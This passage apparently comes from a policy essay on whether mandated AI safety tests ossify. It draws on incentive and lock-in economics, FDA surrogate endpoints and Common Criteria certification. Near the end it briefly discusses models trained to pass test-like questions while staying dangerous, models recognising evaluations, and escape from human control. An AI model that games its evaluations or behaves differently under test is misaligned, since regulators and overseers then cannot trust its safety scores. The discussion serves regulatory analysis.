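Here *C*₁₂ is how much the marginal cost of one task rises with effort on the other, *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are how fast each task's marginal cost rises with effort on that task, *r* is the worker's risk aversion, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. In the example, *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is one half, so the best reward is negative when checked work is worth less than half as much as unchecked work.

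The mechanism fails if the tasks are complements. For instance, a required test might reveal odd behaviour that researchers then want to explain by looking inside the model. It also fails if the developer would have done no unchecked work without the rule. If the private benefit of 6 is removed, *b* is zero at every penalty, so the rule has no unchecked work to crowd out. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking unprompted. People who think companies do little safety work voluntarily therefore have less reason to worry about diversion.

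Separating the jobs can help too. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A regulator could have outside evaluators run the required test while a public institute pays for interpretability research. This works less well if both groups draw on the same few experts or the same budget.

### Increasing returns and the dispute about lock-in

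Neither mechanism explains why anyone would keep a test that has stopped working. One explanation is that a test becomes more useful as more people use it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve with adoption and finds that an economy can become stuck with an inefficient one. In one example, the first adopter of technology A gets a payoff of 10, and the first adopter of B would get 4. After 30 adoptions, the payoff from either technology is 13. After 100, it is 20 for A and 34 for B. People who arrive one at a time and consider only their own immediate payoff all choose A, though a large group would do better with B.

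The first evaluator to use a new AI safety test is in the same position as that first adopter of B. The evaluator has no earlier scores to compare with and no ready-made software, and the regulator has never seen the test.

The economist Paul David made a similar argument in 1985 about the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, lists David's three conditions for lock-in: parts that must fit together, gains from using a common technique, and investments that are hard to reverse. Required tests could meet all three. Their scores feed into risk thresholds and reports, their results are more useful if everyone uses the same test, and companies train staff to run them. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extended the idea to institutions.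 He argued that people coordinate through expectations formed by past experience, and that an organisation's channels and codes for passing information resemble long-lived equipment.

Liebowitz and Margolis think harmful lock-in is much rarer than this suggests, as they explain in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. If adopters can foresee that B will win many users, they will choose B from the start. Someone who owns B can also pay early users to adopt it and recover the money later. Using Arthur's payoffs for two rival business locations, they calculate that with 100 eventual entrants, the owner of the better site could profitably spend up to 2,090 to attract firms, while the owner of the worse site could spend up to 1,450.

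Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the history. *Path Dependence* (1998) reports that August Dvorak, who designed the supposedly better keyboard, supervised the US Navy study that favoured it, and that other studies found little or no advantage. Sony's Betamax video recorders had a two-year head start on VHS, but VHS machines could record for longer and outsold Betamax within months of their American launch.

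Liebowitz and Margolis count lock-in as an error only if people could have reached a better outcome given what they knew and the cost of switching. By that standard, a test can ossify without anyone making a mistake. If a better test is worth less than the retraining of evaluators and the years of comparable scores that would be lost, a regulator is right to keep the old one. Critics of ossification need to show that a better test exists and that its benefits exceed the cost of switching.

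Puffert replies that people often lack the foresight this argument requires, and that a technique may become standard before anyone knows which one would have worked best. This seems true of AI evaluation, since it's hard to know which methods will work on models that don't exist yet. However, Liebowitz and Margolis would not call a choice an avoidable error if nobody could have made a better one at the time.

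The more important limit on Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is that it concerns markets. It depends on someone being able to profit from moving everybody to the better option, and a nonprofit that invents a better safety test usually can't. They accept that law has no full equivalent of the entrepreneur, and they are "less sanguine" about lock-in where law develops out of earlier law. Even so, they cite research by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein showing that American states' laws for limited liability companies tended to converge, but not particularly on the earliest version. So the critics seem to have the stronger argument about keyboards and video recorders, but required tests remain more exposed to lock-in than either.

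### Ten markets and one better test

International recognition could add a further reason to keep using an old test. Suppose an AI company sells in ten countries and earns $20 million in each before testing costs. All ten accept an old test, which the company can run once for $2 million. A better test costs $3 million but would save the company $2 million by catching faults that the old one misses. If the company sold in only one country, and either test were accepted there, the company would choose the better test and make $19 million instead of $18 million.

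With ten countries the choice depends on how many of them accept the better test. The old test remains acceptable everywhere.

| Countries accepting the better test | Profit with old test only ($m) | Profit with both tests ($m) | Profit with better test only ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 197 | 19 |
| 5 | 198 | 197 | 99 |
| 9 | 198 | 197 | 179 |
| 10 | 198 | 197 | 199 |

When one country accepts the better test, adding it to the old one costs the company a net $1 million and opens no new market. Replacing the old test would cost $179 million. Even when nine countries accept the better test, replacement would lose $19 million, so the company waits for the tenth. The better test's net advantage is $1 million, so the company would switch sooner only if it earned less than that in the countries that still don't accept it. Puffert describes a similar problem in railways, where a line was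 reluctant to change the width of its track unless its neighbours did too.

The result changes if one country *requires* the better test instead of just accepting it. The company would then run both tests, because a $3 million test is worth running for $20 million of sales. So recognition can keep a better test out only if governments are unwilling or unable to require it. They would be unable to if they had signed an agreement not to demand extra testing.

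The wait also depends on how the agreement is worded. If each country accepts any test that another member has approved, a company needs only one approval to enter all ten markets, and the waiting problem disappears. If members accept results only from methods on a common list, as OECD countries do for chemical safety data, the company has to wait until the list changes.

### When passing the listed test limits liability

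A company may also avoid a better test because of what it might find. Suppose a company has passed the officially listed test and is considering an extra $3 million test. There is a 10% chance that its model has a serious hazard, which the extra test would reveal in time to prevent an accident. Dealing with the hazard would cost $50 million in delays and repairs, and would leave records that an opponent could use in court. If the hazard exists and the company skips the test, it will cause an accident and the company will owe $100 million in damages.

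The extra test has an expected cost of $8 million, which is the $3 million fee plus a 10% chance of the $50 million. It saves an expected $10 million in damages, so it's worth running. But if passing the listed test reduces the company's liability to $20 million, the extra test still costs $8 million and saves only $2 million, so the company has a financial reason not to run it.

The incentive disappears in this example if liability stays above $80 million. Lawmakers could keep it there by treating the listed test as a minimum rather than a full defence. The EU's presumption of conformity is weaker than the protection in the example, because authorities can rebut it and it concerns compliance with the AI Act, not victims' claims for damages. A legal duty to look for hazards that the listed test doesn't cover would also help, if regulators enforced it.

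Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming findings about what a model can do suit developers, because they suggest a powerful product, and also attract the media. Findings about what a model tends to do are harder to communicate. A developer might therefore welcome extra capability tests while avoiding tests of whether its model misbehaves unprompted. Leicht thinks evaluations will stay in this awkward position until policy depends less on developers' voluntary decisions. On this view, a testing requirement could correct this existing bias.

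### Weak floors and well-placed ones

Required standards can also change how companies in a supply chain divide the work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator may set a safety minimum for either or both. The developer moves first, the specialist adds to its work, and they share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. The cost of each company's contribution to safety grows with the square of that contribution.

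In the simplest example, with the revenue split evenly, each company contributes 0.25 without regulation and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Suppose the regulator then requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49. The developer knows the specialist must meet this floor whatever happens, so it contributes nothing. The specialist does all the work and stops at 0.49. Safety falls slightly, the developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the specialist's profit drops almost to zero.

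The loss can be larger than this. Laufer and colleagues' formulas imply that, with an even split, any floor for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces the product's safety to the floor. With a lower floor, the developer prefers to keep contributing as before, and with a floor of 0.5 or above, the product can't be less safe than it would be without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this simple type has some floor that makes the product less safe, as long as both companies get a share of the revenue.

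If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would have preferred this outcome even without a rule, but neither could trust the other to deliver it. Once the developer had done its part, the specialist would have gained by doing less than it had agreed to. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device and suggest this may be why some companies ask to be regulated.

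This is the best formal case that requirements can help everyone, but it assumes away the problem that critics of ossification worry about. The model sets floors on safety itself, which assumes the regulator can observe it. A real regulator sees test results, and two companies that commit to a high score on a decayed test have not committed to much safety. The backfiring result comes from a floor that is too low and in the wrong place, which can happen on the day a rule is passed.

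However, a floor on specialists that was once demanding could fall into the range where it backfires. This could happen if the floor stays fixed while safety becomes cheaper or more profitable, so that companies would have reached a higher level without it. The EU's rules for frontier models don't match this case because they apply to the models' developers, not only to the companies that adapt them. In one of Laufer and colleagues' simulations, with one developer and three specialists, a floor on the developer alone improved safety slightly in all three uses.

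### Size and speed

These models can show that an effect exists under certain conditions, but their numbers are assumptions. In the two-task example, a penalty of 3 halved the unchecked work because the tasks competed strongly for the same resources. If the shared cost term were *ab*/10 instead of *ab*/2, the same penalty would reduce unchecked work by only about 6%. Nobody can tell from theory which figure is closer for interpretability research at an AI company, how often a high-scoring model is very dangerous, or how much a listed test would reduce a company's liability.

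The models are even less informative about speed, though the argument for ossification depends on whether tests lose their value faster than regulators replace them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker decides only once how to divide effort, and Arthur counts adoptions rather than years. In the ten-market example, the arithmetic would be the same whether the last country agreed in six months or thirty years.

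## The record of surrogate endpoints in drug approval

The history of drug approval shows how long the FDA, the US drug regulator, kept accepting measurements that researchers had reason to doubt, and what led it to ask for better ones. Many drug trials measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, instead of the outcome that matters to patients, such as how long they live. A score on an AI safety test is likewise a surrogate for the harm a model would do in use.

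Trials that measure surrogate endpoints take less time and need fewer patients. In a trial that measures survival, researchers have to wait until enough patients have died to compare the groups, whereas a tumour may shrink within months. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, report that early approval based on surrogates has brought important drugs to market about three years sooner. They examined the initial trials for 102 cancer approvals. These trials had a median of 143 patients, and 70 had no comparison group.

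### What makes a surrogate valid

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition, which *Informed decision‐making* sets out in symbols. If a trial shows that a treatment has no effect on the surrogate, that must also be a valid test of whether it has no effect on the true outcome. The main condition is

λ(*t* | *S*, *Z*) = λ(*t* | *S*).

Here λ is the rate at which patients reach the outcome, such as death, at time *t*. *S* is the history of the surrogate up to then, and *Z* is the treatment a patient received. The condition is that doctors who know the surrogate should learn nothing more about a patient's risk from also knowing the treatment. If two drugs lower blood pressure to the same level but patients on one of them have more strokes, blood pressure fails the condition for comparing those drugs.

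Prentice also required that the surrogate predict the outcome, so that λ(*t* | *S*) differs from λ(*t*), and that any effect of treatment on the surrogate change the average risk of the outcome. Prediction is much easier to establish than the main condition, which holds only if the treatment's whole effect passes through the surrogate. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Researchers also need data on the true outcome to check it, but they use surrogates to avoid waiting for those data.

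Thomas Fleming and David DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, described four ways a surrogate can fail:

- The surrogate is not on the path by which the disease does harm, so changing it doesn't help.
- The disease does harm by several paths, and the drug acts only on the one that includes the surrogate.
- The drug works by a path that bypasses the surrogate, so the surrogate misses a real benefit.
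- The drug has effects of its own, unrelated to the disease, and these may be harmful.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore gave them drugs that suppress the beats, expecting to save lives. The FDA had already approved two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, when researchers at 27 centres began a trial in June 1987 to test whether suppressing the beats reduced deaths.

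The researchers recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six irregular beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried the drugs openly. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), one of the three study drugs suppressed the beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and only those patients entered the main comparison. The researchers then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. The trial therefore tested the drugs on the patients whose surrogate results were most encouraging.

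In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. The final analysis, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991), reports the deaths over an average of ten months of follow-up.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
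| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs suppressed the beats, but patients taking them died more than twice as often. The researchers couldn't explain why, though the result fits the last of Fleming and DeMets's routes, in which a drug does harm of its own. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for milder side effects would have had no warning. Testing of the third drug, moricizine, continued until August 1991, when researchers stopped it early as well because of excess deaths, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

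The suppression of irregular heartbeats shows how a plausible but bad surrogate can stay in everyday use. Heart attack survivors often die of heart problems anyway, so without a comparison group, doctors would have attributed each death to the disease rather than the drug. The surrogate was bad from the start, so this isn't a case of ossification.

### HIV and blood pressure

Some surrogates have worked very well. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, and the company must then run a confirmatory trial. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) traces this route to the AIDS crisis, when patients were dying while new drugs went through full trials.

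Early HIV trials relied on counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. In the Concorde trial, published in 1994, patients who took zidovudine early had higher counts than those who waited, but their three-year survival was no better (92% compared with 94%). In the late 1990s the FDA turned to viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, after pooled trials had linked lower viral loads to slower disease. Drug combinations that suppressed the virus later made HIV manageable for most people who could get them. The FDA had thus replaced a weak surrogate with a better one within a few years.

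Lower blood pressure is a good enough surrogate to support full approval of a drug. The evidence comes from many trials of drugs that work in different ways, so the benefit is less likely to come from a peculiarity of one drug. Ettehad and colleagues pooled 123 trials in 2016 and found that each 10 mmHg fall in systolic pressure reduced strokes by about 27% and deaths by about 13%. But blood pressure doesn't capture every difference between drugs. In 2000, researchers dropped doxazosin from a large American trial because patients taking it developed heart failure about twice as often as those on an older drug, a diuretic, although blood pressure in the two groups differed only slightly.

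### Accelerated approval of cancer drugs

Cancer drugs now account for most accelerated approvals, and their surrogates have a weaker record. The most common are response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink) and progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies).

*FDA Should Reassess Postmarket Trials for Cancer Drugs Approved via Accelerated Pathway* (Brennan, 2019) reports on a study by Bishal Gyawali and colleagues of 93 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs between 1992 and May 2017. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival for 19 of the 93, or 20%. For another 39, the trials showed improvement only in a surrogate, which was the one used for approval in 19 cases and a different one in 20. The 20% figure is low partly because 24 of the trials were delayed, pending or still running, according to The Hospitalist.

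*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covers only approvals with more than five years of follow-up, and counts either longer survival or better quality of life as a benefit. Of the 46 approvals, 20 had shown a benefit, 19 had not, and 7 still had no result.

BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* objects that failing to demonstrate longer survival in a trial is different from showing that a drug doesn't help. The objection is fair, particularly when patients in the comparison group later switch to the new drug. Gyawali's team accepts that imatinib, a drug for a form of leukaemia, had such large effects that it didn't need a survival trial. But imatinib is unusual, and a surrogate is a poor substitute for the outcome if, after five years, it's still unclear whether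 half of the drugs help.

The gains are also very uneven. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that early access gave patients on Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, 76,164 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022. Three approvals accounted for 68% of those years. Fewer than half of the patients took a drug for a use in which it lengthened survival, and 17% took one for a use that later lost its approval.

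Tibau and colleagues followed 166 cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval after a median of 3.1 years, and 30 had been withdrawn after a median of 3.8 years. The other 34 were still unresolved.

The confirming evidence was often itself a surrogate. Among 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues examined, 19 relied on overall survival and one followed a negative trial. Nearly all the rest relied on progression-free survival or response rate. Gyawali told Brennan this was contradictory, because there is no reason to require another trial if the same surrogate is enough to confirm the benefit.

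The FDA has continued in this direction despite the criticism. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study by Brian Shkabari and colleagues of 385 adult cancer approvals. Between 2006–2010 and 2021–2025, the share whose main measure was response rate rose from 10% to 42.6%, while the share that relied on survival fell from 40% to 18.7%. Most recent approvals based on surrogates were regular approvals, which don't require a confirmatory trial. This is closer to what could happen under a presumption of conformity, where companies favour a cheaper measurement because the regulator accepts it. It isn't pure ossification, since no rule obliges companies to use response rate and they can still measure survival.

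### The 2022 reform

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power over accelerated approvals. Earlier that year, a government inspector had found that confirmatory trials were behind schedule for 35 of the 104 drugs that had not completed them. The FDA had also faced an outcry for approving the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm on a surrogate endpoint after its advisers had judged the evidence of real benefit too weak.

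The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report on progress every 180 days instead of every year, and the FDA can withdraw approval faster. Some evidence supports starting trials early. In Tibau and colleagues' sample, drugs whose confirmatory trial was already running at approval reached regular approval after a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years for the others. But companies may start trials sooner when a drug is promising, so the rule might not save that much time.

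*FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) describes the first use of the withdrawal procedure, on the blood cancer drug Pepaxto. The FDA had approved the drug in February 2021 based on response rate. The confirmatory trial then missed its main goal and appeared to show that patients on the drug died sooner. In September 2022, outside advisers voted 14 to 2 that the balance of benefits and risks was unfavourable. The FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it 231 days later, whereas two earlier contested withdrawals had taken 11 and 30 months from proposal to decision. The withdrawal still came about 17 months after the advisers' vote.

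Most companies withdraw a drug voluntarily when the FDA asks. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 25 withdrawals of cancer approvals since 2021, compared with 6 between 1999 and 2021, although the FDA had begun to act before the law passed. They also describe Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease in children, which failed to meet the main goal of its confirmatory trial. The FDA still gave it full approval and extended its use to more patients.

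The new powers apply to drugs, not surrogates, so the FDA can withdraw a drug that shrank tumours without lengthening life and still accept tumour shrinkage as evidence for the next company's drug. The law also doesn't require confirmatory trials to measure survival or quality of life. To address the surrogates themselves, Gyawali's team had suggested a continually updated database of how well each one predicts outcomes in each type of cancer.

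### Diabetes drugs after 2008

The FDA did change the evidence it required for diabetes drugs. For decades a company could get approval by showing that its drug lowered blood sugar. That seemed reasonable because high blood sugar damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. But many people with type 2 diabetes die of heart disease, and approval trials were too small and short to show how a drug affected the heart.

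The FDA approved rosiglitazone in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. In May 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and found that patients taking it had 43% higher odds of a heart attack, with a confidence interval of 3% to 98%. In February 2008 researchers stopped part of ACCORD, a separate trial testing whether lowering blood sugar to near-normal levels would prevent heart disease. In the group aiming for those levels, 257 patients had died, compared with 203 under ordinary treatment. The ACCORD result looks like the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure further does harm.

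In December 2008 the FDA told companies developing diabetes drugs to rule out a serious increase in heart risk. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8 times the risk in the comparison group. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company had to run a larger trial after approval. The FDA set the limits on uncertainty but left companies considerable freedom in how to meet them. It still judged whether a drug worked by its effect on blood sugar.

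Companies ran these trials to show that their drugs did no harm, but several drugs also had unexpected benefits. In a 2015 report on 7,020 patients with diabetes and heart disease, 3.7% of those taking empagliflozin died from heart and circulatory causes, compared with 5.9% of those taking a placebo. In a 2016 trial of liraglutide in 9,340 patients, the figures were 4.7% and 6.0%. Differences in blood sugar were too small to be a likely explanation, so much of what these drugs do had not shown up in approval trials that measured blood sugar. Doctors now give empagliflozin to people with heart failure who don't have diabetes. The trials also revealed a harm from saxagliptin, with 3.5% of patients on the drug hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 2.8% on placebo.

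The original alarm may have been exaggerated. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions on rosiglitazone in 2013, after a re-examination of a later trial of the drug. In 2020 it proposed dropping the general requirement for heart trials, because those completed so far had not found the increase in heart attacks it had feared. Companies had spent heavily on these trials, and some of that money might otherwise have gone to other research. But it would be hard to argue that the requirement held back knowledge, and the FDA was willing to retire it after about twelve years.

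### What carries over to AI tests

Prentice's condition gives a precise criterion for whether an AI safety score means the same thing for every model. *S* would be the score, *Z* would be how the developer trained the model, and the outcome would be harm in use. If one developer removes a dangerous ability and another teaches its model to refuse questions that resemble the test, both models might get the same score even though the second is much more dangerous. The score would then fail the condition even if it had predicted harm well among earlier models, just as irregular heartbeats predicted death until doctors started suppressing them with drugs.

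Drug regulators can eventually check a surrogate against the true outcome, because researchers can count deaths and assign patients at random. For the gravest AI risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or that escapes human control, nobody can run a trial that waits for the outcome to occur. A few years without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence against a small annual risk. Evaluators can measure something closer to the outcome, as they did in a randomised trial of AI help in a biology laboratory, but it is still a surrogate. The diabetes approach would suit common harms better, such as bad medical advice or successful fraud, where researchers could compare outcomes for people who use a model and people who don't.

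AI evaluators must worry that the model they are testing will recognise the test. Drug researchers don't have this problem with a drug, although they do keep patients and doctors from knowing who received it, because people's expectations affect results. A drug also stays the same while it is studied, as rosiglitazone did between 1999 and 2007. If a confirmatory trial of an AI model took 3.1 years, the median for cancer drugs, the developer would probably have replaced the model long before the trial ended, and the findings might not apply to the new one.

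The FDA introduced a new requirement 19 months after Nissen and Wolski's warning, and the first trial to show a benefit reported almost seven years after that. Such delays would be far too long for AI, so a regulator would need to plan how to check a test when it adopts it. It could accept the test provisionally, as the FDA does with drugs, on condition that researchers were already comparing its results with evidence closer to real harm. Acceptance would lapse on a fixed date unless the comparison supported the test. A record like the one Gyawali's team proposed could also show which kinds of model each test had worked on, so that evaluators didn't assume it would work on new kinds.

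## The record of Common Criteria security certification

A government that buys firewalls, like one that regulates AI models, can't examine every product itself, and the products change faster than its rules. Since the late 1990s, many governments have relied on Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of computer products. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that 5,394 products had obtained a certificate by November 2023. Member countries accept one another's certificates, so the scheme also shows how international recognition affects a test over time.

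### From protection profile to certificate

Suppose a company wants to sell a firewall to the US government. Government experts or an industry group may already have written a protection profile, which lists the security requirements for firewalls. The company writes a security target, which specifies the exact version of its product, the parts that evaluators will examine and the security functions those parts perform. It then chooses an accredited commercial laboratory and pays it to evaluate the product.

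The laboratory's staff set up the firewall by following the company's instructions. They test it, look for vulnerabilities and record evidence for each step of a published methodology. A national authority, which in the US is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), reviews their work and issues the certificate. The authority publishes the security target and a summary report, but the laboratory's full report stays confidential, as the former evaluator Patel explains in *SoK* (2026).

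Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, members accept each other's certificates without repeating the evaluation. Five countries signed the arrangement in 1998, and it now has more than thirty members. US policy, described in the US Government Accountability Office's *Information Assurance* (2006), has required evaluated products in national security systems since July 2002. Agencies can ask to postpone compliance if the evaluated products lack current technology, so officials evidently foresaw that certified products could be out of date.

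Traditionally, the security target also named one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels. The table summarizes GAO's descriptions of the levels and gives the number of American-validated products at each, from Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007).

| Level | What the evaluation involves | Products, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent tests against the specification; review of user guidance | 5 |
| 2 | Examination of the product's structure | 90 |
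| 3 | Checks on some of the vendor's test results and on its search for obvious vulnerabilities | 33 |
| 4 | Examination of the design; independent search for obvious vulnerabilities | 53 |
| 5 | Partly formal design; search for weaknesses that moderately capable attackers could use | 3 |
| 6 | Verified, partly formal design; the same search for highly capable attackers | 0 |
| 7 | Formal design; independent confirmation of all the vendor's test results | 2 |

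An assurance level measures how deeply evaluators examined a product against the vendor's claims, not how secure the product is. A level 2 firewall that claims to resist skilled attackers may be safer than a level 4 firewall that claims only to keep out careless employees. The vendor also sets the limits of the examination. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a certified network camera whose security target treated its network connection as always trusted, so evaluators probably never tested that connection.

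### Windows 2000 at level 4

Microsoft obtained a level 4 certificate for Windows 2000 in October 2002, after three years and millions of dollars, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). Evaluators used the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which was written for well-managed organisations whose users are not hostile and covers only "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security.

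In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro translated this as advice not to connect the computer to the internet, use email or install software from anyone you don't fully trust. He argued that a higher evaluation level would not have helped, because it would only have given more confidence that Windows met inadequate requirements. He accepted that no more complete profile existed for operating systems, and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better.

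Shapiro also exaggerated when he claimed that a level 4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. On a cryptography mailing list, a contributor named Jim quoted the standard's description, under which evaluators analyse a subset of the implementation and search independently for vulnerabilities. Jarvis replied in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004) that people often overstate what a level shows about security. But Shapiro thought the scheme's supporters were partly responsible. In *Windows 2000 declared secure* (2002), he accused them of "grade inflation", which he attributed to their fear that people would otherwise think assurance was impossibly difficult.

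The profile was already too weak for most uses when Microsoft got its certificate, so it had not ossified. But the certificate quickly became outdated. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* lists three editions of Windows 2000, each with the third service pack and one specific fix. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched the month before. Administrators who had installed the patch were safe from the worm but were no longer running the version evaluators had examined.

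### Costs, benefits and missing measurements

The GAO study found that evaluation had benefits. Of the 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported some benefit, usually help in choosing what to buy. NIAP officials said that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed products. Ten agencies had also used the process for systems where no rule required it, which suggests they valued the evaluations for their own sake.

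Certification was expensive and slow. In 2004 NIAP estimated that a level 2 evaluation cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months, and that a level 4 evaluation cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. Shostack quotes these figures sceptically in *Common Criteria*. According to laboratory officials, vendors also spent an average of about six months preparing documents before testing could start. Ten of the 18 agencies told GAO that products on the approved list were not the latest versions. Daniel Kent of the network company Cisco says in Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. In the same article, Helmut Kurth, who ran a testing laboratory, says that testing could take as little as two to four weeks, and that laboratories and vendors should evaluate products while they are still in development.

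Nobody could say whether the benefits of certification justified the costs, because NIAP had not collected data on the flaws that laboratories found or the resulting fixes. Its officials blamed confidentiality agreements between laboratories and vendors. GAO recommended collecting summary figures, and the Defense Department agreed, but GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented. NIAP had a tight budget and had prioritised reorganising its oversight and charging vendors for validation. Without such figures, an authority can't easily tell when a test has stopped finding anything useful. AI regulators could avoid this problem by requiring evaluators to report what each test found and what the developer changed as a result.

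### The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory

A laboratory depends on vendors for its income, so it has a reason not to be too strict. If it demands expensive changes, the vendor may take its next product to a competitor. Buyers can do little to penalise a lenient laboratory, since its certificates count as much as any other laboratory's and its full reports are confidential. Shapiro told Route Fifty that vendors were already negotiating with evaluators and switching to another evaluator when they didn't get what they wanted.

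International recognition makes this problem worse by giving vendors more laboratories to choose from. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Route Fifty that some foreign laboratories were making a fortune because their evaluations were easier than American ones. He and Shapiro thought such financial interests made the scheme hard to reform. A mutual recognition agreement for AI tests would have the same weakness if developers could take their models to the member with the least demanding evaluators.

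As safeguards, national authorities review each evaluation, and in the US another body inspects the laboratories every year. But reviewers are expensive and hard to replace. NIAP lost about ten in fiscal year 2005, when the number of products under evaluation was rising, and training each replacement took one to two years. According to slides presented at ACSAC (2005), a computer security conference, developers were also presumed to disclose all the vulnerabilities they knew of under the American scheme.

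Nextgov's *NIAP chief touts Common Criteria* (2004) reports that every product evaluated so far had passed, and that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30% of them. The high pass rate doesn't prove that laboratories were lenient, because, as Shostack points out, vendors can keep correcting a product in private until it passes. This improves security if they fix the flaws, but GAO found that they could also remove a faulty feature from the evaluation. A buyer who saw only the certificate might not realise that the feature was still in the product.

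AI developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice also find their own outside evaluators. A regulator could weaken the evaluators' incentive to be lenient by assigning them to developers and paying them from a common fund.

### Flaws in certified chips

In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how a software library on Infineon's security chips generated encryption keys. In many cases an attacker could work out a secret key from the matching public key. Chips with this library had passed evaluation at high assurance levels, and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards contained such a chip.

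Certification records didn't make it easy to find the affected products. An incident memo sent to EU governments in June 2017 named two vulnerable products. Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same library, and its government didn't learn of the danger until September, close to local elections with online voting. *sec-certs* links 16 certificates directly to the flaw and finds another 119 that refer to those 16, though a reference doesn't always mean a product contains the faulty part.

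In 2019, researchers disclosed TPM-FAIL, a vulnerability in chips that protect keys inside computers. The time a chip took to sign data revealed information about its secret key. One of the chips, made by STMicroelectronics, was certified under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2, an American standard for cryptographic products.

In 2024 Thomas Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, disclosed EUCLEAK, a timing weakness in another Infineon library. An attacker would need the device itself and specialist equipment, so the danger to most users was small. But the weakness had existed for 14 years, and about 80 evaluations at the highest levels had missed it.

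Those 80 evaluations were probably not independent. When a company builds a smart card on a certified chip, evaluators can rely on the chip's earlier evaluation and concentrate on what is new. This saves much repeated work, but one oversight can carry over into many certificates. International recognition has the same effect when other countries accept a result without checking it.

These failures aren't clear evidence of ossification either. Researchers had been publishing timing attacks since 1996, so evaluators already had a suitable method for finding the weaknesses reported in TPM-FAIL and EUCLEAK. They either didn't apply it to the faulty step or didn't apply it well enough. A newer standard would not necessarily have prevented that.

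### What certificates predict

Three famous failures are too few to judge how well certification works across thousands of products. Janovsky and colleagues wrote software for *sec-certs* that compared 5,356 certificates, most of them already archived, with the US National Vulnerability Database. They found 362 certified products with at least one known vulnerability. This is a minimum, because the software could match only 684 certificates to products in the database. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date.

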